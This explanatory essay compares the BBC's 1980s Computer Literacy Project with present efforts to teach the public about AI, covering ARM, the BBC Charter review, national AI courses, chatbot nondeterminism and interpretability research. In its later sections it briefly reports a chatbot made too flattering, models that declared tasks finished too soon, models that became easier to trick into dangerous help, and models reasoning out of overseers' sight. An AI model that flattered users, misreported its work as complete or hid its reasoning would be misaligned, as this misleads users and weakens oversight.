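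Price explains part of this. At £399 the better model cost at least four times as much as a ZX80, and a buyer still needed a television and a cassette recorder. One of Blyth's respondents called it "too damned expensive" for him and for his school, which had three machines for 1,500 pupils. Sinclair did more than the BBC to put computers into poorer homes, but viewers there had to follow demonstrations in a dialect of BASIC that their own computers didn't use.

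Men's greater interest in home computers was already clear in the 1980s, and Haddon made it one of the two main subjects of the thesis. Price does not explain the difference, since boys and girls in the same household had the same computer. Haddon traced part of the history of this difference through the male hobbyists who built the earliest kits and through arcade games. The BBC presented its machine as a general tool, but by 1983 people mostly used home computers to play games.

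The BBC recognised the problem while the project was running. An episode of *The Learning Machine*, its sceptical 1985 series, began with the absence of girls from the typical computer class. Robert Albury, who had co-written the *Microelectronics* report, produced it. Celia Hoyles, a professor of mathematics education in London, examined the myths about girls and computing. Judith Whyte, who worked on a project to interest girls in science and technology, said that people linked computers with boys and men from an early age. Pamela Geisler, who ran a company, spoke of women's fear of technology and lack of confidence in experimenting with it.

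Geisler's point about experimenting matters because the project's method depended on people making mistakes and trying again. Those who had been told that computers were not for them were more likely to take the first error message as proof of it. *The Computer Programme* gave viewers the example of Phyllis Arandale and her sweet shop, but the two presenters at the keyboard were men.

None of this shows that the project widened the gaps between the sexes or between classes. It may have narrowed both a little, since colleges and the referral service were open to everybody and the programmes cost nothing extra to watch. But the hands-on part, which the BBC considered essential, went mainly to people who already had money and some experience.

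### Acorn and ARM

The project's largest measurable results were commercial. Acorn's turnover grew from less than £1 million in 1979–80 to over £20 million in 1982. Furber said that without the BBC's name Acorn had been a small start-up making "interesting little fun machines for hobbyists". The BBC put its own profit from the computer at £2.5 million in 1983, and Blyth estimates that the eventual total exceeded £6 million. Some of this paid for programmes and some for the Domesday Project of 1986, for which schools and community groups collected photographs and descriptions of their local areas.

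Acorn used its good years to look for a successor to the 6502, the processor in the BBC Micro. Furber and Sophie Wilson thought the available chips were too slow. Hopper knew of research at Berkeley into reduced instruction set computing (RISC). A RISC processor carries out a small set of simple instructions very quickly and leaves the software to combine them into more complicated operations. In October 1983 Furber and Wilson visited the company in Arizona that was developing the 6502 further. They expected something grand but found people working in a bungalow, with school pupils doing some of the design on Apple computers. They decided they could design a processor too.

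Acorn's designers took eighteen months to develop the processor. The first chips arrived on 26 April 1985 and were running BBC BASIC by three o'clock that afternoon. By then Acorn was in serious trouble. It had spent heavily trying to sell in America, and had set ambitious targets for the Electron just as the home computer market collapsed. In February the Italian firm Olivetti had bought 49 per cent of the company for £12 million. Acorn put the new processor into its Archimedes computer in 1987, but sales were too low to support the design team. Apple wanted the chip but did not want to buy it from a competitor, so in November 1990 Acorn, Apple and the chip manufacturer VLSI Technology set up a separate company, ARM. It licensed its designs to other manufacturers instead of making chips itself. By 2012, 90 per cent of smartphones had ARM processors.

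Blyth traces ARM's success directly to the BBC Micro. This link is stronger than any between the project and the nation's programming skills, because one can follow the people and the product from one company to the next. But much else contributed to ARM's success, including the Berkeley research, Cambridge University's computer scientists and Apple's interest.

ARM's success is also a different kind of result from public computer literacy. Acorn would have earned the same money from a computer that its buyer never switched on, and ARM's engineers did not need a more computer-literate public to design a good chip. A government that wanted a semiconductor industry might reasonably count ARM as a return on its support for school computers, but ARM's success is not evidence that television taught people to control computers.

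### Did anybody measure the sense of control?

Neither Blyth nor the BBC's archive reports a study that asked viewers whether they felt less dominated by computers after the series. The closest evidence is a questionnaire Blyth ran thirty years later, which asked people what had first interested them in computers. She sorted nearly three hundred written answers into five common themes, one of which was a sense of empowerment, of getting the technology to do what they wanted.

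One respondent, Mike, described almost exactly the change the BBC hoped for. He had known computers from television series, as mysterious machines that sometimes went wrong and tried to take over the world. Then he bought one, a ZX Spectrum rather than a BBC Micro, and the idea that he could "do what I liked with it seemed magical". Another respondent, Jane, wrote that early experience had left her unafraid when the technology changed every few years, which suggests that some people stayed confident after they had moved on from their first computer. But these are a few respondents from a group of enthusiasts, most of whom had been young and keen. The adults the makers of the *Horizon* film worried about in 1978 were more likely to be warehouse workers in their fifties, who are hardly represented.

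People can also feel in control when they are not. The learner who typed `FOR N=5 TO 1` felt sure of the result and was wrong. A good study would have measured both confidence and competence, by asking people how confident they were and then giving them something to predict or correct. It might have found that the programmes raised confidence more than competence, which would have mattered because overconfident users check less. It might equally have found people like Skinner's owners, who could operate their computers but were unsure what to do with them.

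To measure control at work, researchers would have needed to ask employees different questions, such as whether they understood the system their employer was installing, whether anybody had consulted them about it, and whether they had objected to anything.

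## Who now proposes to teach the public about AI, and what would they teach?

Ministers, universities and technology companies have all proposed ways to teach the public about AI. Their plans mix four kinds of teaching: how to use AI systems, how to spot their output, how they work, and how to control or refuse them. The plans seldom name control as an aim and give the least room to the fourth kind of teaching, which is closest to what the BBC's staff remember wanting from the Computer Literacy Project in the 1980s. Nobody measured whether that project gave people a sense of control.

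### The Green Paper

*Britain's Story* (2025), the UK government's Green Paper on the BBC's next Royal Charter, proposes a role for the BBC in teaching the public about AI. The Charter sets out the BBC's purposes, governance and funding. The current one expires on 31 December 2027, and ministers expect the next to last at least until the end of the 2030s.

In a section on technology, the government says it wants the BBC to be a trusted guide to technological change, supporting basic digital skills and helping the public to "understand AI, engage with it constructively and understand its impacts". Ministers could write this into the Charter as a general aim. They also asked for views on giving the BBC a new role in developing its audiences' digital skills, including AI skills, and a duty to explain its own use of AI. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, might enforce that duty. The BBC already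 uses generative AI to turn its radio commentary on English Football League matches into text for its sports app, and journalists oversee the result.

The UK government did not attach a syllabus, but its press summary grouped AI skills with possible new duties on misinformation and media literacy, which could shape the lessons. If AI teaching grows out of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team of 60 journalists, it will probably concentrate on false stories and faked video. People do need to recognise faked video, but that skill does not help a care worker whose employer has started using an AI system to allocate shifts, or somebody deciding whether to give an AI agent their email password.

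The government's wording also differs from the BBC's old slogan, because a person who engages constructively with AI has already decided to use it. Ministers come closest to discussing refusal in a passage about the BBC's own personalised services, where they say audiences should have the option to say no when the BBC collects data about them.

Ministers did not mention the Computer Literacy Project in their main passage on AI. They illustrated the BBC's technical record with the outside broadcasts of the 1920s, the teletext service Ceefax in the 1970s and iPlayer in 2007. Journalists made the comparison instead. The Register's *BBC tapped to stop Britain being baffled by AI* pointed out that the new aims closely echoed the project's, and traced the story through the BBC Micro to ARM, whose technology has gone into more than 325 billion devices. It dated the project's launch to 1979, at least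 two years too early. According to the article, the BBC would teach people to recognise AI-generated content, judge how reliable it is and write basic prompts.

In Liverpool Hope University's *Liverpool Hope academic calls on incoming BBC Director General*, Professor David Reid urges the BBC to explore what he calls "Reith 2.0", after its first director-general. This would be a trusted AI platform under national control, meant to improve public understanding. Reid is asking the BBC to repeat the step it took in 1980, when it sought a computer of its own.

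A duty in the Charter would survive a change of television controller, an advantage the original project lacked. Radcliffe, Innes and their colleagues had to keep persuading the channels' controllers, who eventually wanted to move on. But governments can remove such duties. The previous Charter gave the BBC the purpose of bringing the public the benefits of emerging technologies, and the present one, in force since 2017, omits it. The BBC's principal research engineer has said that as the corporation's income fell, spending on research and development became harder to justify.

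The duty would also raise a question about editorial independence. In the 1980s the BBC picked the subject and ministers supported it, whereas now ministers are suggesting the subject while their own industrial policy promotes AI. The government promises to protect the BBC's independence, and nothing in the Green Paper would stop a producer from being critical. But a minister who disliked a series like the sceptical *Learning Machine*, which the BBC made while ministers were promoting computers in schools, could now complain that it failed to help people engage constructively.

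The BBC has already held a themed week on AI, called AI Unpacked, without waiting for a new Charter. A week of programmes can interest people in the subject, roughly as *The Silicon Factor* did over three evenings in 1980. But Joan, the imagined bookkeeper, learnt BASIC afterwards, in an evening class.

### Fewer viewers and less money

Joan came across *The Computer Programme* because it was on one of three channels. A series in the same slot would now reach far fewer people like her. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026) reports that broadcast television reached 92 per cent of people in the UK in an average week in 2015 but only 54 per cent in 2025. Ofcom's *Media Nations 2026 UK report* (2026) puts the figure for 2022 at 71 per cent. If the numbers are comparable, nearly half of the ten-year fall came in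 the last three years. The Green Paper says that "over a quarter" of people no longer watch live television every week, which is a smaller share than the 2025 figure implies, probably because it reflects a different measure or an earlier year.

Far more people still use the BBC in some form. VideoWeek (2026), citing the BBC's latest annual report, puts the figure at 81 per cent of UK adults in an average week, down from 84 per cent in 2024/25. But that includes people who only listen to the radio in the car and won't come across a documentary about language models. Viewers choose what to watch on iPlayer, so a series on AI would mostly reach people who were already curious. The 1982 audience was curious too, but late-night television also put the programme in front of people who had not sought it out.

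Some programmes still draw mass audiences. ITV and the BBC reported peaks of 18 million viewers for England's quarter-final in the 2026 World Cup and 24 million for the semi-final, and *The Celebrity Traitors* was among the most watched titles of 2025. A two-minute item shown next to such a programme might reach more beginners than ten half-hour programmes on their own. The BBC also has routes into homes and schools that Radcliffe's team lacked. Its children's news programme, *Newsround*, reaches 3.4 million seven- to eleven-year-olds a week in schools. Its Bitesize website had 3.8 million visitors a week during the pandemic, and another site, Skillswise, offers adults free help with reading, writing and arithmetic, the same field as the BBC's Adult Literacy Project.

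Younger people are harder to reach through the BBC's own services. Only 70 per cent of under-16s used the BBC in an average week in 2024/25, and YouTube accounted for 28 per cent of the video that children watched. The BBC therefore plans to make more programmes especially for YouTube. The peers accept that it must, but warn that it gives up access to data about who watches and some control over how its programmes appear. Lessons about AI raise a further problem, because YouTube belongs to Google, which sells the Gemini chatbot. Google's recommendation software would help decide which viewers saw the BBC's advice about Google's products.

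Money is the other constraint. The BBC's income from the licence fee, which households pay to watch live television or iPlayer, has fallen by over 30 per cent in real terms in a decade, and the corporation is trying to save £700 million a year by March 2028. S&P Global (2026) puts the BBC Group's latest annual deficit at £121 million, up from £112 million, and the number of licences in force at 23.3 million, down by 539,000. At the April 2025 price of £174.50, the lost licences would bring in about £94 million a year. *Report warns of risks to BBC's tech infrastructure from proposed savings* (Priestley, 2026) describes a warning from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, that further cuts could weaken the BBC's data and cyber capability and delay the replacement of ageing technology.

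The Lords committee concludes that if the government gives the BBC new responsibilities, in media literacy for example, it must either fund them adequately or admit that the BBC will have to do less elsewhere. Government departments paid for parts of the 1980s project, and some of the profit from the BBC Micro went back into programmes. A successor could not count on such help, and a campaign about other companies' chatbots would have nothing comparable to sell.

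In early December 2026 the government had still not settled the role or the funding. In October, MPs on the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee had warned in their *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) of "managed decline" if nothing changed. One option is to charge the licence fee to households that only watch streaming services. The research firm Ampere Analysis estimates that this could raise an additional £1.6 billion a year, according to Priestley (2026) in *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*. Speculation about the change has already prompted a petition with 600,000 signatures. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that he had made no decision, according to Hibbs (2026) in *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*. Inquisitr's *Lisa Nandy says UK considering household levy* (2026) reports that on 8 December the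 culture secretary was also considering a levy on every household, an idea she had ruled out in July. She expected to publish the White Paper, which will set out the government's chosen policy, before Christmas.

### Lessons for pupils and workers in England

Schools may reach young people sooner than the BBC can. In November 2025 a review of England's curriculum, led for the government by the education researcher Becky Francis, recommended replacing the GCSE in computer science with a broader one in computing. Schools had concentrated on computer science since 2014, and the review's concern was that pupils who dropped the subject could leave with little teaching in digital literacy. In 2012 the Royal Society had the opposite concern, that schools taught too little beyond digital literacy.

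Ministers accepted the change to the GCSE and said they would explore a new qualification in data science and AI for students aged sixteen to eighteen. They also planned to make citizenship compulsory in primary schools, where pupils would learn to recognise misinformation. At the time, they expected to publish the new curriculum by spring 2027 and have schools start teaching it in September 2028. A pupil who was fourteen when the review appeared will have taken GCSEs before then.

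The government's main effort for adults is a partnership with employers and technology companies. In June 2025 ministers set a target of training 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030, and in January 2026 they raised it to 10 million and opened the free courses to every adult. Accenture, Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce were among the founding partners. Some courses take less than half an hour. Learners practise tasks such as drafting text and administrative work, and those who pass an approved course earn a digital badge.

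The government's website for the scheme, the AI Skills Hub, works a little like the BBC's Computer Referral Service, directing people to courses run by other organisations. But the referral service sent people to nearby classes and clubs, often with a teacher and a computer in the room. The hub lists online courses, many of them from the companies whose products the learner will go on to use.

Ministers announced early on that the partners had delivered a million courses. This figure has the same weakness as the claim that 160,000 people took *30 Hour BASIC*, since one person may take several courses and a twenty-minute introduction counts as much as a week's study. It would be better to measure what learners can do afterwards, such as noticing when a chatbot has left something out of a summary.

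### Finland teaches the principles

Finland offers the clearest example of a national campaign that teaches people to understand AI. In May 2018 the University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a Finnish technology company, opened a free online course, Elements of AI. They wanted to teach the basics to one per cent of the population, about 55,000 people, and sign-ups soon passed that number. In December 2019, as its presidency of the Council of the European Union ended, the Finnish government offered the course to the rest of the EU in every official language. The new goal was to reach one per cent of EU citizens, about 4.5 million people, by the end of 2021.

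That goal proved too high. Sign-ups had only passed a million by 2023, even counting those from outside the EU. That is still a very large number for a university course. About 40 per cent of participants were women, according to the organisers, while the main users of the BBC Micro in 1982 were mostly men. Sign-ups are a poor measure of learning, however, because studies of free online courses usually find that only a small minority finish, often around one in ten.

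The course's six chapters cover what counts as AI, problem solving, probability, machine learning, neural networks and AI's effects on society. Learners do exercises throughout and don't need to program. They can earn a certificate by completing most of the exercises and getting at least half of them right.

In the chapter on probability, for example, learners use Bayes' rule, a method for working out how far a piece of evidence should change one's mind. The course presents the rule as odds, which need only pencil and paper. Suppose a teacher puts a hundred essays through software sold as a detector of AI writing. Five of the essays came from a chatbot, and the software flags 80 per cent of chatbot essays but also 10 per cent of those that pupils wrote themselves.

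- Before the check, the odds that any one essay came from a chatbot are 5 to 95.
- A flag is eight times as likely on a chatbot essay as on a genuine one, because 80 divided by 10 is 8.
- Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 40 to 95. Of every 135 flagged essays, 40 came from a chatbot and 95 did not.

So about 70 per cent of the pupils the software flags have done nothing wrong. This happens even though the software misjudges few essays, because genuine essays are so much more common. A teacher who can do this sum has a good reason to refuse to act on the flag alone. Strictly speaking, the lesson is about understanding, but it also gives the learner some control.

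The university launched the course four and a half years before ChatGPT appeared. Much of it has lasted because it teaches principles instead of products. A lesson on the buttons of a 2018 translation program would be useless now. However, these principles are far removed from what people do every day. Learners can work through a simple neural network by hand and still not know whether to let an AI agent send an email on their behalf.

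### Estonia hands out the chatbot

Estonia, by contrast, has started by supplying AI tools. In February 2025 its president, Alar Karis, announced AI Leap, a programme to give upper secondary pupils and their teachers free access to them. The name refers to Tiger Leap, the campaign that put computers and internet connections into Estonian schools in the late 1990s, so Estonia too is using an earlier computing project as a model. The state and private donors share the cost through a foundation. OpenAI was the first supplier, with a version of ChatGPT for education.

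The organisers planned to start in September 2025 with 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh years and about 3,000 teachers, and to add vocational schools and a new intake a year later. The initial ratio is one teacher for every six or seven pupils, much better than England achieved in the 1980s by training two teachers from each school. The organisers also began with the teachers, giving them time to learn the tools before their pupils received them.

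The organisers argued that pupils were already using chatbots, mostly without guidance, so a school that ignored the subject would leave them to pick up bad habits. The strongest objection is that a pupil who gets an essay from a chatbot may learn less than one who writes it. To address this, the organisers wanted a version of the chatbot that would prompt pupils to think before it gave them an answer, and they presented the programme as being about learning as well as technology. OpenAI agreed to study the results with researchers from the University of Tartu and Stanford University.

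Estonia's pupils all have the same tool, so a teacher can prepare one lesson for everybody, an advantage the BBC Micro also had. But OpenAI can alter the model during the school year, and a class may get thirty different answers to one question.

### The companies as teachers

A company that pays for AI lessons stands to gain from them. People who learn on Microsoft's software will probably keep using it, and their employers will find it easier to buy. The Open University, which works with the BBC to provide follow-up materials for BBC programmes, also relies on help from companies. The presenter of its *It's All Academic Podcast #11* (2026) describes the free AI section of the university's learning site as co-produced with Microsoft.

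AI companies know their products, can update a course the day a feature changes, and can pay for teaching that colleges could not afford. Their courses sometimes go beyond prompting. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed its AI Fluency course with two university academics, and the course begins with delegation, the part of user control that involves deciding which work to give to an AI system and which to keep.

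An AI supplier has a reason to tell customers to check an answer before relying on it, because customers who get into trouble may leave. It has much less reason to show them how to switch to a rival, do the job with a fixed open-weight model on their own computer, or argue at work that the task should not be automated at all. The government's partnership also includes large employers, which would rather have staff who use the new system well than staff who object to it.

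The BBC had some of this problem too in the 1980s, since it put its name on Acorn's computer and shared in the profits. But Coll and Allen had decided what the computer must do for learners before any firm won the contract, and Acorn did not own the colleges that taught the courses. In the present adult scheme, suppliers provide much of the teaching.

The BBC would also have its own interests in teaching the public about AI. Early in 2025 its journalists gave four chatbots access to the BBC's website, asked them questions about the news, and found significant problems in about half of the answers, including errors in quotations attributed to BBC articles. A few months later the BBC threatened legal action against Perplexity, which makes one of the chatbots, over the use of BBC content. The research would make good teaching material, since viewers could compare a chatbot's summary with the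 original story. They would also need to know that the BBC is in dispute with some AI companies and might one day sell others a licence to its archive.

### How much of the teaching is about control?

The table sorts five plans by what learners would practise. The entries for England's schools are the plans of November 2025.

| Plan | Using AI | Spotting AI output | Understanding how it works | Controlling or refusing it |
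|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC role in the Green Paper | Digital skills, including AI | Close to work on misinformation | A stated aim, along with AI's impacts | An option to refuse the BBC's own data collection |
| England's schools | Wider digital literacy | Misinformation lessons | Computing; possible AI qualification for over-16s | No headline plan |
| England's adult courses | Most of the content | Checking results | Brief introductions | Little |
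| Elements of AI | Very little | Part of the last chapter | Five of six chapters | Indirectly, through judging evidence |
| AI Leap | Learning with a chatbot | Judging its answers | Some | Knowing when to work without it |

None of the five makes control or refusal its main subject. Where either appears, it is usually a by-product of another skill, as in the teacher's sum about flagged essays, and it almost always concerns a person alone with a chatbot. In 1982 Joan asked what would happen when her employer bought a computer. Today she might ask whether she is entitled to see why an AI system rejected her job application, or to ask for a person to review it. Those are matters of law and workplace bargaining, which a trade union may be better placed to teach than a software company.

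The OECD, a research organisation of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission give control more space in their draft outline for schools of May 2025. They divide AI literacy into engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Managing includes deciding whether a task suits an AI system, dividing the work between the person and the system, and giving the system clear instructions and standards to meet. The draft had support from Code.org, an American charity that technology companies help to fund, so company money does not rule out such content. The OECD also plans to test fifteen-year-olds on media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international comparison of school systems. Governments tend to teach what PISA measures, so a test of whether pupils can direct an AI system and catch its mistakes could do more to get control taught than a line in the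 BBC's Charter.

The other planners have understandable reasons for leaving control out. Prompting is easy to demonstrate in twenty minutes, and employers ask for it. Faked videos alarm voters, and schools already know how to teach probability. Control is harder to teach because it depends on what the supplier allows. A BBC Micro owner could change any line of a program, while a chatbot user can change only the settings the company currently offers.

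## What can an ordinary user control in an AI system?

Chatbot users choose settings and decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Users of an agent also decide which files and accounts it can access. The table compares chatbots and agents with the BBC Micro on the five properties that made control teachable in 1982.

| Property | BBC Micro | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | One dialect of BASIC | Varies with the subscription, the settings, the user's past chats and chance | Varies also with the files and accounts it can reach |
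| Unchanging | BASIC in a read-only chip | The company can replace the model overnight | The websites and programs it works with change too |
| Documented | A User Guide that stated the rules | Help pages and test reports that describe what usually happens | The same, plus a list of permissions |
| Inspectable | LIST showed every instruction | The user sees the answer but not what produced it | Sent messages and altered files leave a record |
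| Owned by the user | Bought outright | Rented, on the company's terms | Rented, but it works in accounts the user owns |

The biggest change in documentation is the move from stating rules to describing tendencies. The BBC Micro's User Guide could state what the BASIC keyword NEXT does. The system card that OpenAI published with its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, a long report of safety tests, describes how the models tended to behave in those tests. A learner whose prediction has failed cannot look up the rule there because nobody wrote one.

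### The squares again, and a letter

Suppose a woman called Meera now has Joan's old job at the builders' merchant in Leeds and uses a chatbot at work. She asks it for the squares of the whole numbers from 5 to 1. The BASIC learner's program for this task printed 25 and stopped because it lacked the words STEP -1. Meera expects 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, and a current chatbot will almost certainly give her those numbers, because people who write "from 5 to 1" nearly always mean counting down.

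If she asks the chatbot again tomorrow, the numbers will be the same, though they may come in a table with an explanation instead of a bare list. She can check them on paper, but she cannot see what produced them or fix a wrong one by changing a line of code. She could tell the chatbot about the mistake and get a better answer, but the correction might not carry over to her next conversation.

Meera can get round this by asking for a spreadsheet formula or a short program instead of the numbers. Once the chatbot has written the formula, it runs on her own computer without the chatbot and gives the same result every time, and she can read and alter it. If she can read a formula, this gives her most of the control that the BBC Micro offered, though only for that one task.

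Her next request has no single right answer. She wants a short letter to Mr Hughes, a customer the firm would like to keep, who is three months late in paying £1,840. She can predict that the letter will be polite and ask for the money, but not whether it will offer him instalments, threaten interest or refer to a telephone call that never took place. A second attempt will give her a different letter. She can check every fact and promise in the letter, which matters most because Mr Hughes may hold the firm to them. Correcting it is less precise than editing a BASIC program, where replacing line 10 left line 20 unchanged. If she says "Don't offer instalments", the offer will probably go, but a sentence she liked may go with it.

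The programmer Simon Willison runs a public version of this test by asking each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) compares four OpenAI models at three levels of effort, which govern how much computing goes into an answer. All twelve pictures show a recognisable pelican and bicycle, though some birds steer and pedal more convincingly than others. Anybody could have predicted the pelican from the request, but not details such as one bird's trailing red scarf or another's green cap and seaside setting.

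### Why the answers vary

The variation comes mainly from the software choosing each word partly by chance. Suppose that at one point in the letter the model gives "settle" a probability of 0.6 and "pay" 0.4. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a number called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It then picks a word at random according to the adjusted probabilities.

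- At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4.
- At 0.5, the software squares them to get 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31.
- At 2, it takes their square roots, and they rescale to 0.55 and 0.45.
- As the temperature approaches zero, the likelier word wins every time.

If the model chooses "settle" with probability 0.6 and "pay" with probability 0.4, two drafts will use the same word with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the letter contains twenty such independent choices, the chance that two drafts match on all of them is 0.52²⁰, or about one in 480,000.

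Ordinary users cannot normally choose a model's temperature. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a paper in the philosophy of language, an engineer sets it to suit the application, because text becomes stilted when it is too low and makes little sense when it is too high. The paper also notes that at any temperature above zero, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question. Some models let programmers adjust the setting, but *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 did not.

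Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer twice. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at that setting, and about 24 per cent of runs gave distinct outputs with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. When the prompts were altered slightly, the figures rose to 57 and 27 per cent, and at a temperature of 0.7 almost every run produced something new. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to today's chatbots, but the cause remains. The processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, rounding as they go, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions and on how many other requests the computer is handling at the same time. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can control for this, according to *Sharing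 State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025), while a customer of a closed model cannot.

These hardware effects are tiny. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared word probabilities across several types of processor and several batch sizes. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 moved enough to change the text. This fits Meera's two requests, because the number after "25, 16, 9, 4" is nearly certain, while almost none of the wording of a tactful letter is.

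An AI model can give different answers to the same question, even when only one answer is right. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports low consistency among small models in repeated trials of standard multiple-choice tests, where each answer is a single letter. An answer stays the same across trials when the model assigns it a probability close to 1, whether or not it is right. An ordinary chat window does not display these probabilities, but Meera can get a rough idea of them by asking the same factual question in three separate conversations. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree and all be wrong.

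Variation between runs also matters less to a user who wants a good result and doesn't mind which one. When researchers used GPT-5 to write test cases, they ran the same job three times. The cases could differ from run to run, but the success rate was close to 96 per cent every time. Variation is more of a problem for a teacher whose thirty pupils are following one worksheet, because their results may differ.

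### What the company decides

Apart from chance, many of the influences on an answer are choices made by the company. The least visible are the standing instructions it adds before the user's first word. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to these instructions and began to publish them. Until then, users could see that something was wrong but could not find the sentence that caused it, as a BASIC programmer would have tried to do.

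Companies also replace the models themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. That August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Releases came faster in 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported the arrival of GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about ten weeks later, with two GPT-6.1 models in between. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that the models declared finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, which would mean they had assessed a version that customers would never use.

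Memory makes one user's chatbot differ from another's. In April 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations as well as the current one. This saves a user from explaining her firm every morning, but a colleague who types the same request for a letter may get a different kind of letter because of an earlier chat that neither of them remembers. She can switch the memory off or use a temporary chat. A teacher who wanted a class to compare answers would have to ask everyone to do the same.

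The company makes other decisions on its own servers, and users see only the effects. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying customers, with a separate Pro version for some. According to OpenAI's safety report on that model, the company can make it refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Mowshowitz (2026), citing the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that after testing GPT-6.2, OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse because they had become easier to trick into giving dangerous help. There are often good reasons for such decisions, since a setting that let Meera remove every safeguard would also let a fraudster remove them. But a person whose request is refused may be unable to tell whether the cause was the wording, the subject, the account or a recent update.

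### How far do experts understand the models?

In 1982 somebody could always have answered a puzzled learner's question. Sophie Wilson, who wrote BBC BASIC, could have pointed to the instructions that made the faulty loop print a single 25. No engineer can do that for a sentence in Meera's letter. Anthropic introduces the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, its published research on the inside of models, by writing that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

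Researchers can record every number a model computes on the way to a word. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that these numbers, called activations, come in long lists that people cannot easily decode. It also describes a tool that turns activations into readable text, so researchers can get some idea of what a model is processing before it answers.

For years Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to take models apart into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026 its researcher Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved hard, while turning its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to watch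 for bad behaviour, but they are not reliable enough to be its main defence. Google DeepMind's equivalent team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Nick Cammarata, of the start-up Goodfire, thinks the field gave up too soon, though he was once a pessimist himself. He had been discouraged partly by a neuron, a component of an image-recognition model, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, as if the model had packed unrelated ideas together at random. He now believes the neuron was responding to a V shape that the two share. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes another neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which looks arbitrary only to someone who has not watched it develop. In a preliminary audit of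 Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of what he counted had one main function and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, gives the sceptics' replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. This contradicts Cammarata's percentage less than it seems to, because Cammarata is estimating how many parts have a recognisable job, and a person could know the job title of everybody in a large firm without being able to say why it turned down a particular loan.

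An explanation of an AI model may also sound right and be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common methods for explaining AI models produce plausible results even for networks whose numbers are random and which have learnt nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

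Meera will never use these methods, but she may well ask the chatbot why it offered Mr Hughes instalments. The chatbot will produce its reply in the same way as it produced the letter. The reply may be accurate, and Anthropic has found some evidence that models can report on their internal states, but she can't tell when it is. Some chatbots also display written reasoning before they answer, which is more useful, though Lindsey warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Both kinds of explanation can leave out the cause of a problem, whereas LIST showed the whole program, including the line at fault.

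### Does a driver need to understand the engine?

Most drivers could not explain how an engine works, yet nobody thinks they have lost control of their cars. By this reasoning, Meera needs to know what a chatbot does but can leave its inner workings to experts. This is a good argument against requiring people to study neural networks before they use a chatbot to write a letter. Radcliffe's team came to a similar view about programming.

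Drivers do, however, rely on a car that responds the same way from day to day. They learn how hard to press the brake by pressing it many times. Manufacturers can now change how a car brakes by software update, as Tesla did in 2018 to shorten one model's braking distance, but pressing the pedal still slowed the car. Drivers also see their mistakes at once, because a car steered too far to the left heads for the kerb, whereas a false sentence in an AI-written letter looks just like a true one. Finally, much of a driver's safety comes from other people, including the examiner who passed them, the mechanics who test their brakes every year, and the lawmakers who set braking standards.

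So the driving analogy shifts the problem to the user's knowledge of the subject. Meera can control the letter to Mr Hughes because she knows the account, as a driver knows what a kerb is. She would have much less control over a letter about a point of German contract law, although the chatbot would be just as easy to use and the letter would read just as well. She most needs to understand the subject, and the people who rely most on a chatbot are often those who know the subject least.

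A second argument, which goes further, is that plain language gives people who can't program more command than BASIC ever did. This is true of the power to direct a machine. The owner of a BBC Micro had full command of a computer that did very little, and current agents are far more useful. According to InfoQ (2026), GPT-6 Astra can fill in forms on screen, update customer records, analyse data, and install and test software. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its ordinary screens. By lunchtime, Meera could have a program for matching invoices to payments that Joan could not have written after a year of evening classes.

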